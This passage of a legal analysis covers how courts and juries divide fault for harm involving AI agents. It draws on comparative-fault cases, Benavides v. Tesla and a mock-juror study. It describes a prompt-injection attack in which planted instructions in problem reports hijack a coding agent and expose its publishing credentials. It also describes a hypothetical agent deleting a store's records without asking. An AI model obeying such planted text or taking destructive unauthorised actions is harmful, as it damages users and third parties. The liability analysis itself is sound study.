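Suppose the altered version had instead erased a design studio's files, causing a $1,000,000 loss. The studio sues the careless companies, which ask the jury to assign most of the fault to the attacker.

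Some states allow this. Under Indiana's comparative fault statute, fault includes intentional acts, and jurors must consider people who are not in court. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), the Indiana Supreme Court therefore let a jury assign fault to a criminal in a suit against the owner of the property where the crime took place. The court added that jurors may still give the careless party the larger share, for example because the crime could not have happened without that carelessness. It cited similar approaches in Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota.

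Other courts have refused the comparison. In 1988, an intruder entered an apartment near New Orleans through a bedroom window and raped the tenant, who could not identify him. The window locks were inadequate, the lighting was poor, and the management had misled the tenant about security. The trial judge kept the rapist off the verdict form and made the management company pay all $180,000 in damages. The Louisiana Supreme Court upheld that result in *Veazey v. Elmwood Plantation Associates, Ltd* (1994).

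Open Casebook's *Defenses* includes the court's three reasons and the separate opinions. First, a company generally shouldn't be able to reduce its fault by pointing to a crime it had a duty to prevent. Second, jurors would assign most of the fault to the rapist, so landlords would have less reason to improve security. Third, deliberate wrongdoing and carelessness differ in kind, so they often can't be truly compared. The court left judges free to allow the comparison in other cases.

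Justice Hall's dissent answers the third reason well. Louisiana already compared careless parties with strictly liable ones, who may not be at fault, so comparing two kinds of actual fault should be easier. Hall would have limited the company's liability to half the damages, or $90,000, under a Louisiana rule that at the time divided the risk of a missing wrongdoer between the victim and the other defendants.

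Florida's highest court took the majority's side in *Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald* (1997). An unknown gunman had shot Lawrence McDonald in the parking lot of a Jacksonville Wal-Mart. The jury, which could not assign fault to the gunman, assigned 75% to Wal-Mart and 25% to the shopping center's owner. The court approved because it thought it "irrational" to reduce a company's liability because of the crime its security was supposed to stop.

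*Jones v. Budget Rent-A-Car Systems, Inc* (1999) shows how much this choice can matter. A rental car crashed into Vivian Jones's home. The driver said a stranger had attacked the car and grabbed the wheel. The jury assigned 30% of the fault to Budget and 70% to the stranger, and the trial judge cut the award from $41,914 to $18,814. The cut was smaller than 70%, probably because Florida then had joint liability for many economic losses. The reduced award is consistent with an economic loss of $8,914, which Budget owed in full, plus 30% of the other $33,000. An appeals court restored the whole award because of *Merrill Crossings*.

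Business groups disliked such results. Florida Trend describes a case in which a jury found a restaurant only 20% at fault for a rape by a customer, but an appeals court made the restaurant's owner pay all the damages. In 2023, Florida's legislature responded with a statute, *Premises liability for criminal acts of third parties*, that requires jurors to consider the criminal's fault when a lawful visitor sues a property's owner or operator. McDonald's case would now be decided differently. But the design studio was not visiting anyone's property, so it could still try to rely on *Merrill Crossings*. Florida may therefore have left software companies more exposed than shops to liability for strangers' crimes.

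*Veazey* is also a less reliable precedent than it was. Since a 1996 amendment, the Louisiana Civil Code's *Comparative fault* article has required courts to determine the fault of everyone who contributed to a loss, even if nobody knows who they are. In *McAvey v. Lee* (1998), a federal trial judge held that *Veazey* had survived the amendment, but that is hard to reconcile with the new wording. Maraist and Galligan, two law professors whom the judge cited, thought jurors would now have to assign the criminal a share of the fault. They suggested that lawyers could at least remind jurors why the landlord had a duty to provide security.

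### Making the careless companies cover the attacker's share

Section 14 of the *Restatement* volume on apportionment takes a third approach. The jury still assigns the attacker a percentage, but a defendant liable for failing to protect the victim from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" owes the attacker's share as well as its own.

Suppose the jury assigns 70% of the studio's loss to the untraceable attacker and 10% to each of three careless companies. In the table, the state applies several liability unless a row gives another rule.

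| Treatment of the attacker | Studio collects if all three companies can pay | Studio collects if only one can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Counted, several liability | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Counted, section 14 applies to all three companies | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Left out, several liability | $1,000,000 | about $333,000 |
| Left out, joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

If all three companies can pay and they split the bill equally, section 14 costs each about $333,000. If only one can pay, it owes $800,000 even though the jury assigned it 10% of the fault. This is a stronger form of Justice Clark's objection in *American Motorcycle*. In *The Allocation of Fault Between Intentional and Negligent Tortfeasors*, Harris (2020) replies that someone has to bear the risk that the attacker can't pay, and that the careless defendant could have avoided liability by taking care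 or bought insurance.

The Indiana Supreme Court declined to adopt section 14. The state legislature had abolished contribution and, in most cases, joint liability, so a business that paid a criminal's share could never recover the money. Even a right to contribution would be worthless against an attacker nobody can find.

The choice between section 14 and leaving the attacker out matters most when the victim was careless too. Suppose the studio kept no backups, and the jury assigns it 15% of the fault, the attacker 70% and the three companies 5% each. Under section 14 the studio collects $850,000. If the attacker is left out, which courts have done to protect victims, the studio has half of the remaining fault and collects nothing under a 50% bar.

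Section 14 also applies only to companies whose job included guarding against this kind of attack. Cline clearly qualifies, since the main reason to protect publishing credentials is that someone might steal them. If an ordinary bug in another company's software had made the erased files harder to recover, that company would owe only its own share.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Developers train models to ignore planted instructions, so doing that poorly might count as failing to guard against the specific risk. But unlike a landlord with a tenant, Anthropic had no direct relationship with the studio, so it could argue that it had no duty to protect the studio from a criminal. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) criticize the *Restatement* for turning such questions of duty and causation partly into questions about percentages, which they say doesn't reflect what courts do. If they are right,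 a judge might dismiss the claim against Anthropic before a jury assigned any percentages. A judge might also hesitate because *Veazey* and *Merrill Crossings* concerned injured people, and the studio lost only data and money.

### What the companies would spend on defense

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a hijacked agent will cause a $1,000,000 loss, and that each of the three companies can cut that chance by one percentage point for $8,000. Each precaution prevents $10,000 in expected losses, so all three are worth taking. Assume also that a jury assigns no fault to a company that took its precaution and gives each careless company one-seventh as much fault as the attacker.

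If the attacker is assigned a share of the fault and liability is several, a careless company expects to pay $5,000 when the other two companies are also careless, and $3,750 when they are careful. Both amounts are less than the $8,000 cost of a precaution, so no company takes its precaution.

Under section 14, a careless company expects to pay about $16,700 if all three companies are careless and split the bill equally. If the other two are careful, it expects to pay $30,000. Each company therefore does better by spending the $8,000 on care. Leaving the attacker out of the division of fault has the same effect, as long as everyone can pay.

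Harris points out that comparing deliberate and careless fault gives companies less reason to prevent worse crimes. If the attack were so vicious that the jury assigned 97% of the fault to the attacker and 1% to each company, a careless company would expect to pay only about $500. The studio would bear almost all of the loss, even though Cline could have prevented it by deleting one credential.

Section 14 encourages companies to take care only if juries clear the careful ones of fault. If each company expected to pay a third of the loss after every successful attack, no matter how careful it had been, it would skip its precaution, as in the earlier example with fixed shares.

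### Attacks that better training can't rule out

A model developer would say that this is the danger, because nobody yet knows how to make a model ignore every planted instruction. Opus 4.5 followed the planted instruction in every one of Khan's tests. Anthropic reported better results when it released the model in November 2025, but about one attempt in twenty still succeeded, and an attacker who could try ten times succeeded in about a third of cases. Newer models may resist better, but an attacker can post as many problem reports as they like and needs only one to work.

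The developer is right that failing to do the impossible isn't negligence. Section 14 doesn't change this, since it applies only to a defendant who is already liable. A jury would have to find that Anthropic had skipped some reasonable step in training the model, testing it or warning customers, and the attack's success alone wouldn't prove that.

The same argument weakens Cline's position. If everyone knows that strangers can sometimes take control of a model, a company that lets strangers write to its agent should plan for that. Cline's agent had to read and reply to problem reports, which didn't require general permission to run commands. Khan recommended limiting it to reading files and the few GitHub functions the job required. An attacker who hijacked such an agent might have made it post a silly reply, but would have found it much harder to reach the publishing credentials. The limits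 would have cost Cline very little, which makes Cline the least-cost avoider here.

Approval steps also help if an attacker can't bypass them. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval and that this had reduced the exposure. But the attacker used the stolen npm credential to publish without Cline's approval. Cline has since moved npm publishing to a system that verifies where a release was built, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News that companies making this change must also turn off publishing with the older kind of credential, or a stolen one will still work.

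So equal shares of 10% would be generous to Cline. It chose the permissions, ignored a month of warnings and left the stolen credential working after a second warning, whereas Anthropic's model failed in a way Cline should have expected. Anthropic would have a weaker defense if it had sold an assistant for reading and answering email. Such an agent has to read strangers' messages and act on some of them, so cutting its permissions enough to remove the danger would make it useless to the customer. The developer would then have to decide which actions need the customer's approval, and guarding against planted instructions would be central to its job.

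## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides fault between a driver and an automated system

On August 1, 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which had made both the car and its Autopilot software. Because the car was partly driving itself, the verdict is close to a division of fault between the makers and users of an AI agent, which no jury is known to have made. The driver had already settled and was not a defendant at trial. Tesla owes almost $243 million under the judgment, most of it in punitive damages, and has appealed.

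### The crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was steering and had limited the speed to 45 miles an hour, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

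The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records many facts that both sides accepted. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound a warning. McGee admitted that driving safely was his job and that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. He also testified that he had expected a car on Autopilot to stop for a parked vehicle.

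In the about three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He had often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched it on again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

### The case for and against Tesla

The plaintiffs, Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon, argued that the design was defective because it lacked a geofence to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. This list comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla. The plaintiffs also called Tesla's warnings inadequate. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on Card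 Sound Road.

They also blamed Tesla's marketing. Tesla had told viewers in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and in 2017 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that owners would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, though he had probably watched a video of people driving Teslas hands-free.

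In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that it had warned drivers repeatedly, and that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless people while protecting many others. The plaintiffs' own experts had conceded that McGee might have looked for his phone even without Autopilot, and that disabling Autopilot wouldn't have stopped him from accelerating.

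Those concessions make causation the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. The plaintiffs' best answer is that a driver who has to steer is less likely to look away for so long. On design, Tesla said the experts had found no comparable 2019 car with *all* the missing features. But Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to monitor the driver, so two of the three precautions were possible.

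### How the award reached $243 million

The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, all for non-economic harm such as pain and suffering. It awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and the rest to Angulo.

| Award | Jury's figure | Tesla owes | Share assigned to McGee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59,000,000 | $19,470,000 | $39,530,000 |
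| Angulo | $70,000,000 | $23,100,000 | $46,900,000 |
| Compensatory total | $129,000,000 | $42,570,000 | $86,430,000 |
| Punitive damages | $200,000,000 | $200,000,000 | none |
| Total | $329,000,000 | $242,570,000 | $86,430,000 |

Compensation repays a fixed loss, so a larger share for McGee means a smaller one for Tesla. Punitive damages punish a defendant for its own conduct, and the jury awarded them only against Tesla, so McGee had no share of them. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence.

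Heavy punishment can be consistent with a third of the fault, because the 33% only compares Tesla with McGee, who had behaved very badly. It doesn't measure how bad Tesla's conduct was. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages when someone else was mainly responsible. That rule would protect a grossly careless manufacturer whenever its customer was even more careless, which seems hard to justify. The group also says that the case went to trial only on strict liability, so jurors were weighing a defective product against a reckless driver, the comparison that troubled the court in *Daly*.

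### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed Tesla in July (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling is known.

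Tesla's strongest argument against the punitive damages is probably *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages for another Autopilot crash. That court thought the technology was state of the art and the warnings were sufficient. Federal courts normally follow such rulings when they decide questions of Florida law. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it concerned whether a plaintiff could add a claim for punitive damages. Tesla's supporters reply that the plaintiff in *Banner* had already finished gathering evidence.

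Even if some punitive damages survive, the division of fault may limit them. Florida generally caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla wants to apply it only to its $42.57 million share, which would allow $127.71 million. It relies on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), in which Florida's highest court compared a punitive award with compensation already reduced for the victim's fault. Tesla admits that *Coates* didn't expressly settle how to read the cap. It also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to its share of the compensatory damages.

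| Possible result | Tesla pays | Payment per dollar of the $129 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $242.57 million | $1.88 |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $170.28 million | $1.32 |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $85.14 million | $0.66 |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | $0.33 |

The last row shows the dilution problem from the economic model, since Tesla would pay for only a third of the harm. Punitive damages can correct that, but under Tesla's reading, the cap on them shrinks with the defendant's share of fault. A model developer with 10% of the fault for a $1 million loss could then face at most $300,000 in punitive damages, compared with $3 million under Bloom's reading.

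Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). It will pay less than that only if the appeals court removes nearly all the punitive damages or overturns the finding of liability.

### Giving a share to someone who isn't there

McGee had settled with Benavides Leon's family before the trial (*Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*), but he was still on the verdict form. In *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), a passenger whose husband was driving sued the other driver, and the jury found the two drivers equally at fault. Although the husband was not a defendant, the Florida Supreme Court held that the other driver owed only half of the passenger's non-economic damages, because the state's statute required jurors to consider everyone who had contributed to the accident. In a companion case, it held that even an employer immune from suit could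 be assigned a share of fault.

A defendant who wants to blame an absent party must identify or describe that party before trial and then prove its fault. McGee's own admissions made this easy for Tesla. The plaintiffs ended up defending McGee, even though his car had caused their injuries, because each percentage point of fault they took off his share increased what Tesla owed.

Under Florida's several liability, the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's $86.43 million share from Tesla. Of that share, they could keep only what he had paid to settle. Tesla wrote that Angulo "had every right to full compensation from McGee", but few drivers could pay $46.9 million. California would have divided these damages the same way. The punitive award more than covers the shortfall for these plaintiffs, but if the appeals court strikes it down, they will recover a third of their loss plus the settlement.

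The victims bore no fault. If McGee had been the injured claimant, his 67% share of the fault would have barred his claim under Florida's 2023 law. PocketOS's own fault might likewise bar its claim in Texas.

### Absent companies in the AI supply chain

Suppose an accounting firm builds an agent from a free scaffold and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The agent destroys a client's records, causing a $1,000,000 loss, and the client sues the firm. The firm blames the scaffold maker, which has gone out of business, and the model's publisher, which is overseas. If a Florida jury assigns 30% of the fault to the scaffold maker, 30% to the publisher and 40% to the firm, the client collects $400,000. Under joint and several liability, the client could collect the full $1,000,000 from the firm.

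The firm would first have to prove that the absent companies were careless. Its experts could test the open-weight model much as Anthropic tested Mythos 5, but they might never see the publisher's training records. The client could reply that the firm chose these components and should have tested them together. That reply seems strong, especially if the publisher released the model for research and warned against giving it control of important data.

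The client's safest response is to sue every company it can identify before the time limit expires. Even if model publishers were immune from suit, a Florida jury could still assign them fault under *Fabre*, and the client would bear that share of the loss. Courts could avoid this by deciding that a business can't escape its duty of care by handing the work to suppliers. Florida courts have taken that approach to a property owner's duty to keep premises safe.

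### How far the case resembles an agent case

The closest parallel with AI agents is overreliance. McGee repeatedly reset Autopilot, much as some users approve an agent's every request without reading it. A provider whose records show a user doing this hundreds of times has less excuse for being surprised by the misuse. The Chamber objects that Tesla could have reduced its exposure to liability by offering no driver assistance at all. But if a feature makes people less watchful, it is reasonable to expect its maker to deal with that effect, and Tesla already had evidence of it in McGee's record.

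Marketing could matter in a similar way. Advertisements that show an agent working unattended make it more foreseeable that users won't supervise it, and make a user's trust in it look less careless. An injured stranger doesn't need to have seen the advertisements. But McGee's testimony shows how hard it can be to connect a particular advertisement to what a user did.

The parties also disagreed about which Autopilot functions were still active after McGee pressed the accelerator. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing crash data, which their expert recovered, while Tesla said it had made an honest mistake (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*). Bloom found no bad faith but let jurors hear about the episode, which Tesla says turned the jurors against the company. Agent developers often control the main record of what happened, so mishandling it could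 turn a jury against them too.

Other features of the case carry over less well to AI agents. The economic loss rule, which could defeat a claim by PocketOS, doesn't bar claims for death and physical injury, and punitive damages are easier to defend in such cases. Tesla also built the car, wrote the software, set its limits and marketed it. Several companies might share that work in an agent case, so Tesla's 33% share of fault is a poor benchmark for the model developer alone.

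Another major difference is between the driver's role and that of an agent's user. Autopilot was a Level 2 system under the industry's classification, so the driver had to watch the road and remain in control throughout, whereas agents often work while their users sleep. McGee's 67% share of the fault would usually be too high for a user who delegates an overnight job, who is less like him than a user who reviews each command. (Britain's automated-vehicle scheme covers cars that don't need such constant attention.) One verdict also isn't enough to tell how jurors generally divide fault, which researchers have studied with mock jurors.

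### What Tesla did next

Tesla has settled other cases since the verdict. In September 2026, shortly before a jury trial, it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire truck in California in 2023, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* (2026)). IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla also settled a case in June over a pedestrian's death. The Miami verdict may have made Tesla more cautious about juries, but the company had settled similar cases before it. Tesla also had a separate reason to settle the fire truck case, because the judge had allowed the plaintiffs to pursue claims that it misled buyers.

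It is equally hard to credit the verdict with making the cars safer. Before the trial, Tesla had already started using cabin cameras to monitor drivers in 2021 and, after a federal investigation, recalled about two million cars in 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* describes Autopilot as rebranded, but California's motor vehicle regulator had been challenging the name since 2022.

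A company can also respond to a verdict by trying to change the law. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) describes a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems. The bill failed in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

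## An experiment with mock jurors on AI fault

The jurors in *Benavides* could assign fault only to Tesla and George McGee, so nobody knows whether any of them blamed Autopilot itself or, if they did, which of the two they assigned that blame to. Other real verdicts don't show this either, because courts don't let jurors assign fault to software. To study the question, Nguyen and colleagues ran an experiment, published in November 2026, in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases involving generative AI. They divided the fault twice, once with the AI system on the list and once without it. A third round tested whether jurors change their findings once they know what those findings will cost.

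### Three rounds of percentages

The researchers recruited participants online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The participants first learned simplified tests for lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeability.

Each participant then judged two of four short written cases. In the first, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In the second, a man damaged his kidneys by fasting on a friend's advice. In the third, an AI system reproduced a novelist's unpublished manuscript, and in the fourth, an agent deleted a store's data. The victim lost $100,000 in every case.

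In the first round, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company behind the AI system, the person who used it, and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Before the third round, participants learned how the law turns percentages of fault into money. They then gave their final percentages while a calculator showed what each defendant might owe and what the victim could collect.

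A third of the participants learned only comparative negligence and several liability, which have no thresholds. The others learned one rule with a threshold:

- contributory negligence;
- a 50% bar on the victim's recovery;
- joint and several liability for any defendant with some fault;
- joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

Nguyen and colleagues registered their predictions and main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

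### A deletion on a shared server

The data-loss case closely resembles the earlier example of the wholesaler. The owner of an online electronics store suggests sharing a server with his neighbor, who runs a restaurant. The store owner sets up one account with a shared password and keeps both businesses' files there without labels. The server company emails him twice to recommend its free backups and clearer labeling, but he ignores the advice.

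The restaurant owner later gives the password to an agent called GenAIZ and asks it to fix his slow website. He doesn't mention that the server also holds his neighbor's files. The agent finds that the server is full. Because complaints about food deliveries must be resolved within two days, it assumes that order records more than a week old are useless and deletes them without asking. Most of them belong to the store, which can't process orders or returns for months. The store owner sues the restaurant owner and Z Inc., the company that developed and deployed the agent.

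The researchers told participants which precautions each party could have taken and whether that party was obliged to prevent the loss. They wrote these facts to suggest the shares of fault in the last column.

| Party | What it could have done | Obligation to prevent the loss | Intended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store owner (victim) | Follow the advice on backups and labels | Yes, he had promised to manage the server properly | 50% |
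| Z Inc. (developer and deployer) | Make the agent ask before deleting files | No, it didn't have to check who owned the data | 25% |
| Restaurant owner (user) | Tell the agent about the other business's data | No, he had no role in managing the server | 25% |

After the AI system was removed from the list, participants gave the store owner 41.2% of the fault on average, which would entitle him to $58,800 under comparative negligence, but their answers varied a good deal. In 17 of the 51 sets of answers usable for studying a 50% bar, he had between 50% and 70% of the fault before anyone had mentioned the bar. In a state with that bar, he would have recovered nothing under those 17 sets of answers.

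Across all four cases, participants were better at ranking the parties by fault than at deciding how much their shares should differ. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party helped cause the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When those answers counted more heavily against one party than another, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. When the answers about two parties were identical, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. This supports Justice Clark's complaint in *American Motorcycle* that jurors have no common scale for such percentages.

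The disagreement would probably be wider in a real trial, because the researchers' brief descriptions settled questions that lawyers would spend days arguing about, such as whether Z Inc. could easily have added an approval step.

### Where the agent's share went

Of the 190 participants whose answers passed a reading check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. It received some fault in 37% of the answers about the deleted data, but in fewer than 10% of those about the weight-loss plan, where the system had warned people with kidney trouble to see a doctor.

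Some of these participants treated the agent almost as an independent person. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave Z Inc. none. Another gave the agent 35% but pointed out that it could delete files only if its maker let it. At the end of the survey, participants rated how far the AI systems they used could plan, control themselves, or feel pain and pleasure. Those ratings were at most weakly related to how much they blamed the AI, so a lawyer couldn't reliably identify such jurors by asking whether they think of chatbots as people.

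Nguyen and colleagues say that blame "leaks" when the AI system's share moves to the victim or the user instead of the company. They measure this in two ways, which they illustrate with three participants' answers in the manuscript case. The victim was a novelist who had emailed his book to an editor, and the editor had uploaded it to the AI system. In the first round, all three participants gave the novelist 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the editor 35% and the AI system 15%.

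Under the absolute measure, the company should take over the AI system's whole share, which would raise the company's fault from 40% to 55%, and any shortfall counts as leakage. Under the proportional measure, the novelist, company and editor should keep their relative shares. Dividing each share by 0.85 gives the novelist about 12%, the company 47% and the editor 41%, so leakage is only the amount by which the company's share falls short of 47%. To allow for rounding and small changes of mind, the researchers ignored shifts of up to one point or a tenth of the AI system's share, whichever was larger.

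The table shows the three participants' answers in the second round. The last three columns apply them to the novelist's $100,000 loss.

| Where the AI system's 15% went | Novelist | Company | Editor | Novelist is entitled to | Collects under several liability if the editor can't pay | Collects under joint and several liability if the editor can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
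| To everyone in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| To the novelist and the editor | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The participant in the last row moved the AI system's 15 points and also cut the company's share by 10. Leakage in that row is 25 points by the absolute measure and about 17 by the proportional one. In the middle row, it is 8 points by the absolute measure and zero by the proportional one.

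By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 sets of answers that had given the AI system some fault, or 73%. It went only to the user in 31 of them, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%. (That count leaves out two participants who had given the AI system all the fault, because they had assigned no other shares to rescale.)

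The 73% figure depends on a legal judgment that the company should answer for everything its system does. Someone who thinks of the AI system as an absent party who can't pay could reasonably spread its share in proportion, as Clark proposed for insolvent defendants. The lower figure is therefore better evidence that jurors treat victims and users worse once they can no longer blame the software. Even that figure may be slightly too high, because some participants may simply have changed their minds, and the experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI system still on the list.

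Participants also worked alone, whereas jurors deliberate. Other jurors might notice that someone had shifted the agent's fault onto the victim without saying so, and talk them out of it. They might equally agree that a store owner with no backups deserved the loss.

### Whether jurors bend their findings

In the final round, jurors could see that a small change in a percentage might have a large effect on the money. Jurors who had learned a threshold rule rarely acted on this. Their percentages crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 sets of answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the baseline group, whose members didn't know the threshold existed.

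Nine of the ten crossings under a threshold rule favored the victim. Nguyen and colleagues combined the four rules, adjusted for the earlier answers, and estimated that learning about a threshold made a result on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 7.6 points, so the effect could be tiny. No rule had a statistically clear effect on its own.

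These averages include many answers that were unlikely to change. A participant who had already assigned the victim 20% of the fault had no reason to adjust that share because of a 50% bar. Among participants who learned about the bar, there were 27 sets of answers in which the victim's share started between 50% and 70%. In three of them, or one in nine, the share then dropped below the bar. The sample is very small, but it suggests that the bar may matter more in close cases than the overall figure implies.

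One of the three had given the store owner 50% of the fault for the lost data. In the final round, the participant gave the same reasons but made what they called "a small adjustment" to 49%, which was worth $51,000 to the store owner.

Another participant, who had learned the 51% rule for defendants, raised the company's share in the manuscript case from 10% to exactly 51%, which increased what the company could owe from $10,000 to $95,000. The participant justified this by assuming that the company might have assured the editor that the manuscript would be safe, which the case didn't say. Nguyen and colleagues found that participants who explained why they had moved a share across a threshold talked about the facts and never mentioned the rule or the money. An appeals court reading a similar verdict would have trouble telling whether the jury had reconsidered the evidence or chosen the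 percentages to produce the award it wanted.

Real verdicts show a much larger effect. In *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, Best and Donohue (2012) used 823 jury findings from 2001 and 2005 to compare states with pure comparative negligence to states that bar recovery by victims who are more than 50% at fault. The third column of the table below, calculated from their figures, shows what the pure states' results would look like if fewer victims with most of the fault had gone to court, so that they made up only 7.6% of cases.

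| Victim's share of fault | Pure states | Pure states with fewer high-fault victims | States with a bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–39% | 50.0% | 59.2% | 52.0% |
| 40–49% | 12.1% | 14.3% | 19.5% |
| Exactly 50% | 16.0% | 18.9% | 20.9% |
| More than 50% | 21.9% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

Juries in states with a bar assign the victim more than 50% of the fault about a third as often as juries in states without one. After controlling for the type of case, the parties and the state's population, Best and Donohue estimate that a bar makes such a finding 21.5 percentage points less likely.

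The states with a bar have more findings between 40% and 50%, and fewer below 40%, than the states without one. That is what would happen if juries moved some victims down from just above the bar to just below it. The last two columns would match if the only explanation were that people who caused most of their own injuries don't bother to sue where they would get nothing. Best and Donohue point out that lawyers can't predict percentages well enough to produce this pattern by choosing their cases.

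Wisconsin prohibited courts from telling jurors about the bar, whereas courts in most of the other states with a bar told them or could do so. Even so, only one of Wisconsin's 28 juries put the victim's share of fault above 50%, when about six would be expected at the rate in pure states. Best and Donohue think the jurors may have known about the bar anyway. Alternatively, the choice of cases may matter more than they believe, but 28 verdicts are too few to settle this.

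The experiment probably understates how much jurors bend their findings. The researchers reminded participants of their earlier percentages in each round, so anyone who changed sides had to contradict an answer on record. Real jurors often learn about the bar before they have settled on a number, and lawyers may be able to stress how it would affect the victim. But real jurors can also favor one side when they set the percentages and the other when they set the damages. An older experiment that Best and Donohue describe found weak evidence that mock jurors who knew about a bar assigned victims less fault. Those jurors also awarded smaller damages, so victims collected about the same overall. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the loss at $100,000, so their participants couldn't change the damages.

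### The case for joint and several liability

Based on their results, Nguyen and colleagues argue that the law should be changed to hold two or more parties jointly and severally liable if they cause an indivisible loss by carelessly deploying or using generative AI. They note that Nevada and Oregon, which mostly use several liability, already make exceptions for harm such as toxic spills.

Their main argument is that blame often moves from the AI system to its user, who usually has less money than the company. Joint and several liability would let the victim collect from the company anyway. In the last row of the manuscript case table, where the editor can't pay, joint and several liability raises the novelist's recovery from $30,000 to $75,000.

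But $35,000 of that $45,000 comes from the editor's insolvency. The novelist loses that much under several liability even in the first row, where the company absorbed the AI system's whole share. Leakage to the editor adds only $10,000. The proposal therefore rests mainly on the older argument about insolvent defendants in *American Motorcycle*.

The proposal also leaves two gaps. First, it can't restore what victims lose when blame shifts to them, as at least some of it did in 40 of the 97 sets of answers by the absolute measure. In the last row, the novelist still ends up with $15,000 less than in the first. Second, the proposal applies only to a company that has some fault. If a jury agreed with the participant who assigned no fault to Z Inc., the store owner could collect only from his neighbor.

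Nguyen and colleagues also argue that jurors are unlikely to invent fault for an innocent company to give the victim someone who can pay. Their estimate for ordinary joint and several liability is close to zero, at 0.6 percentage points, but the interval runs from -6.4 to 7.5. One participant did something very similar in the kidnapping case, raising the company's fault from zero to 10% after learning the rule, even though the researchers had said there was no evidence that the company's tool made the recording used in the scam. The change, for which the participant gave no reason, made the company potentially liable for $90,000.

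Participants also had less motive to do this than real jurors might. The researchers didn't say who could pay, and the calculator worked out the victim's total recovery as if both defendants could. Real jurors can guess that an AI company has more money than a restaurant owner. Somewhat reassuringly, earlier research by Valerie Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found no simple tendency among jurors to make rich companies pay, although they did hold companies to a higher standard than individuals.

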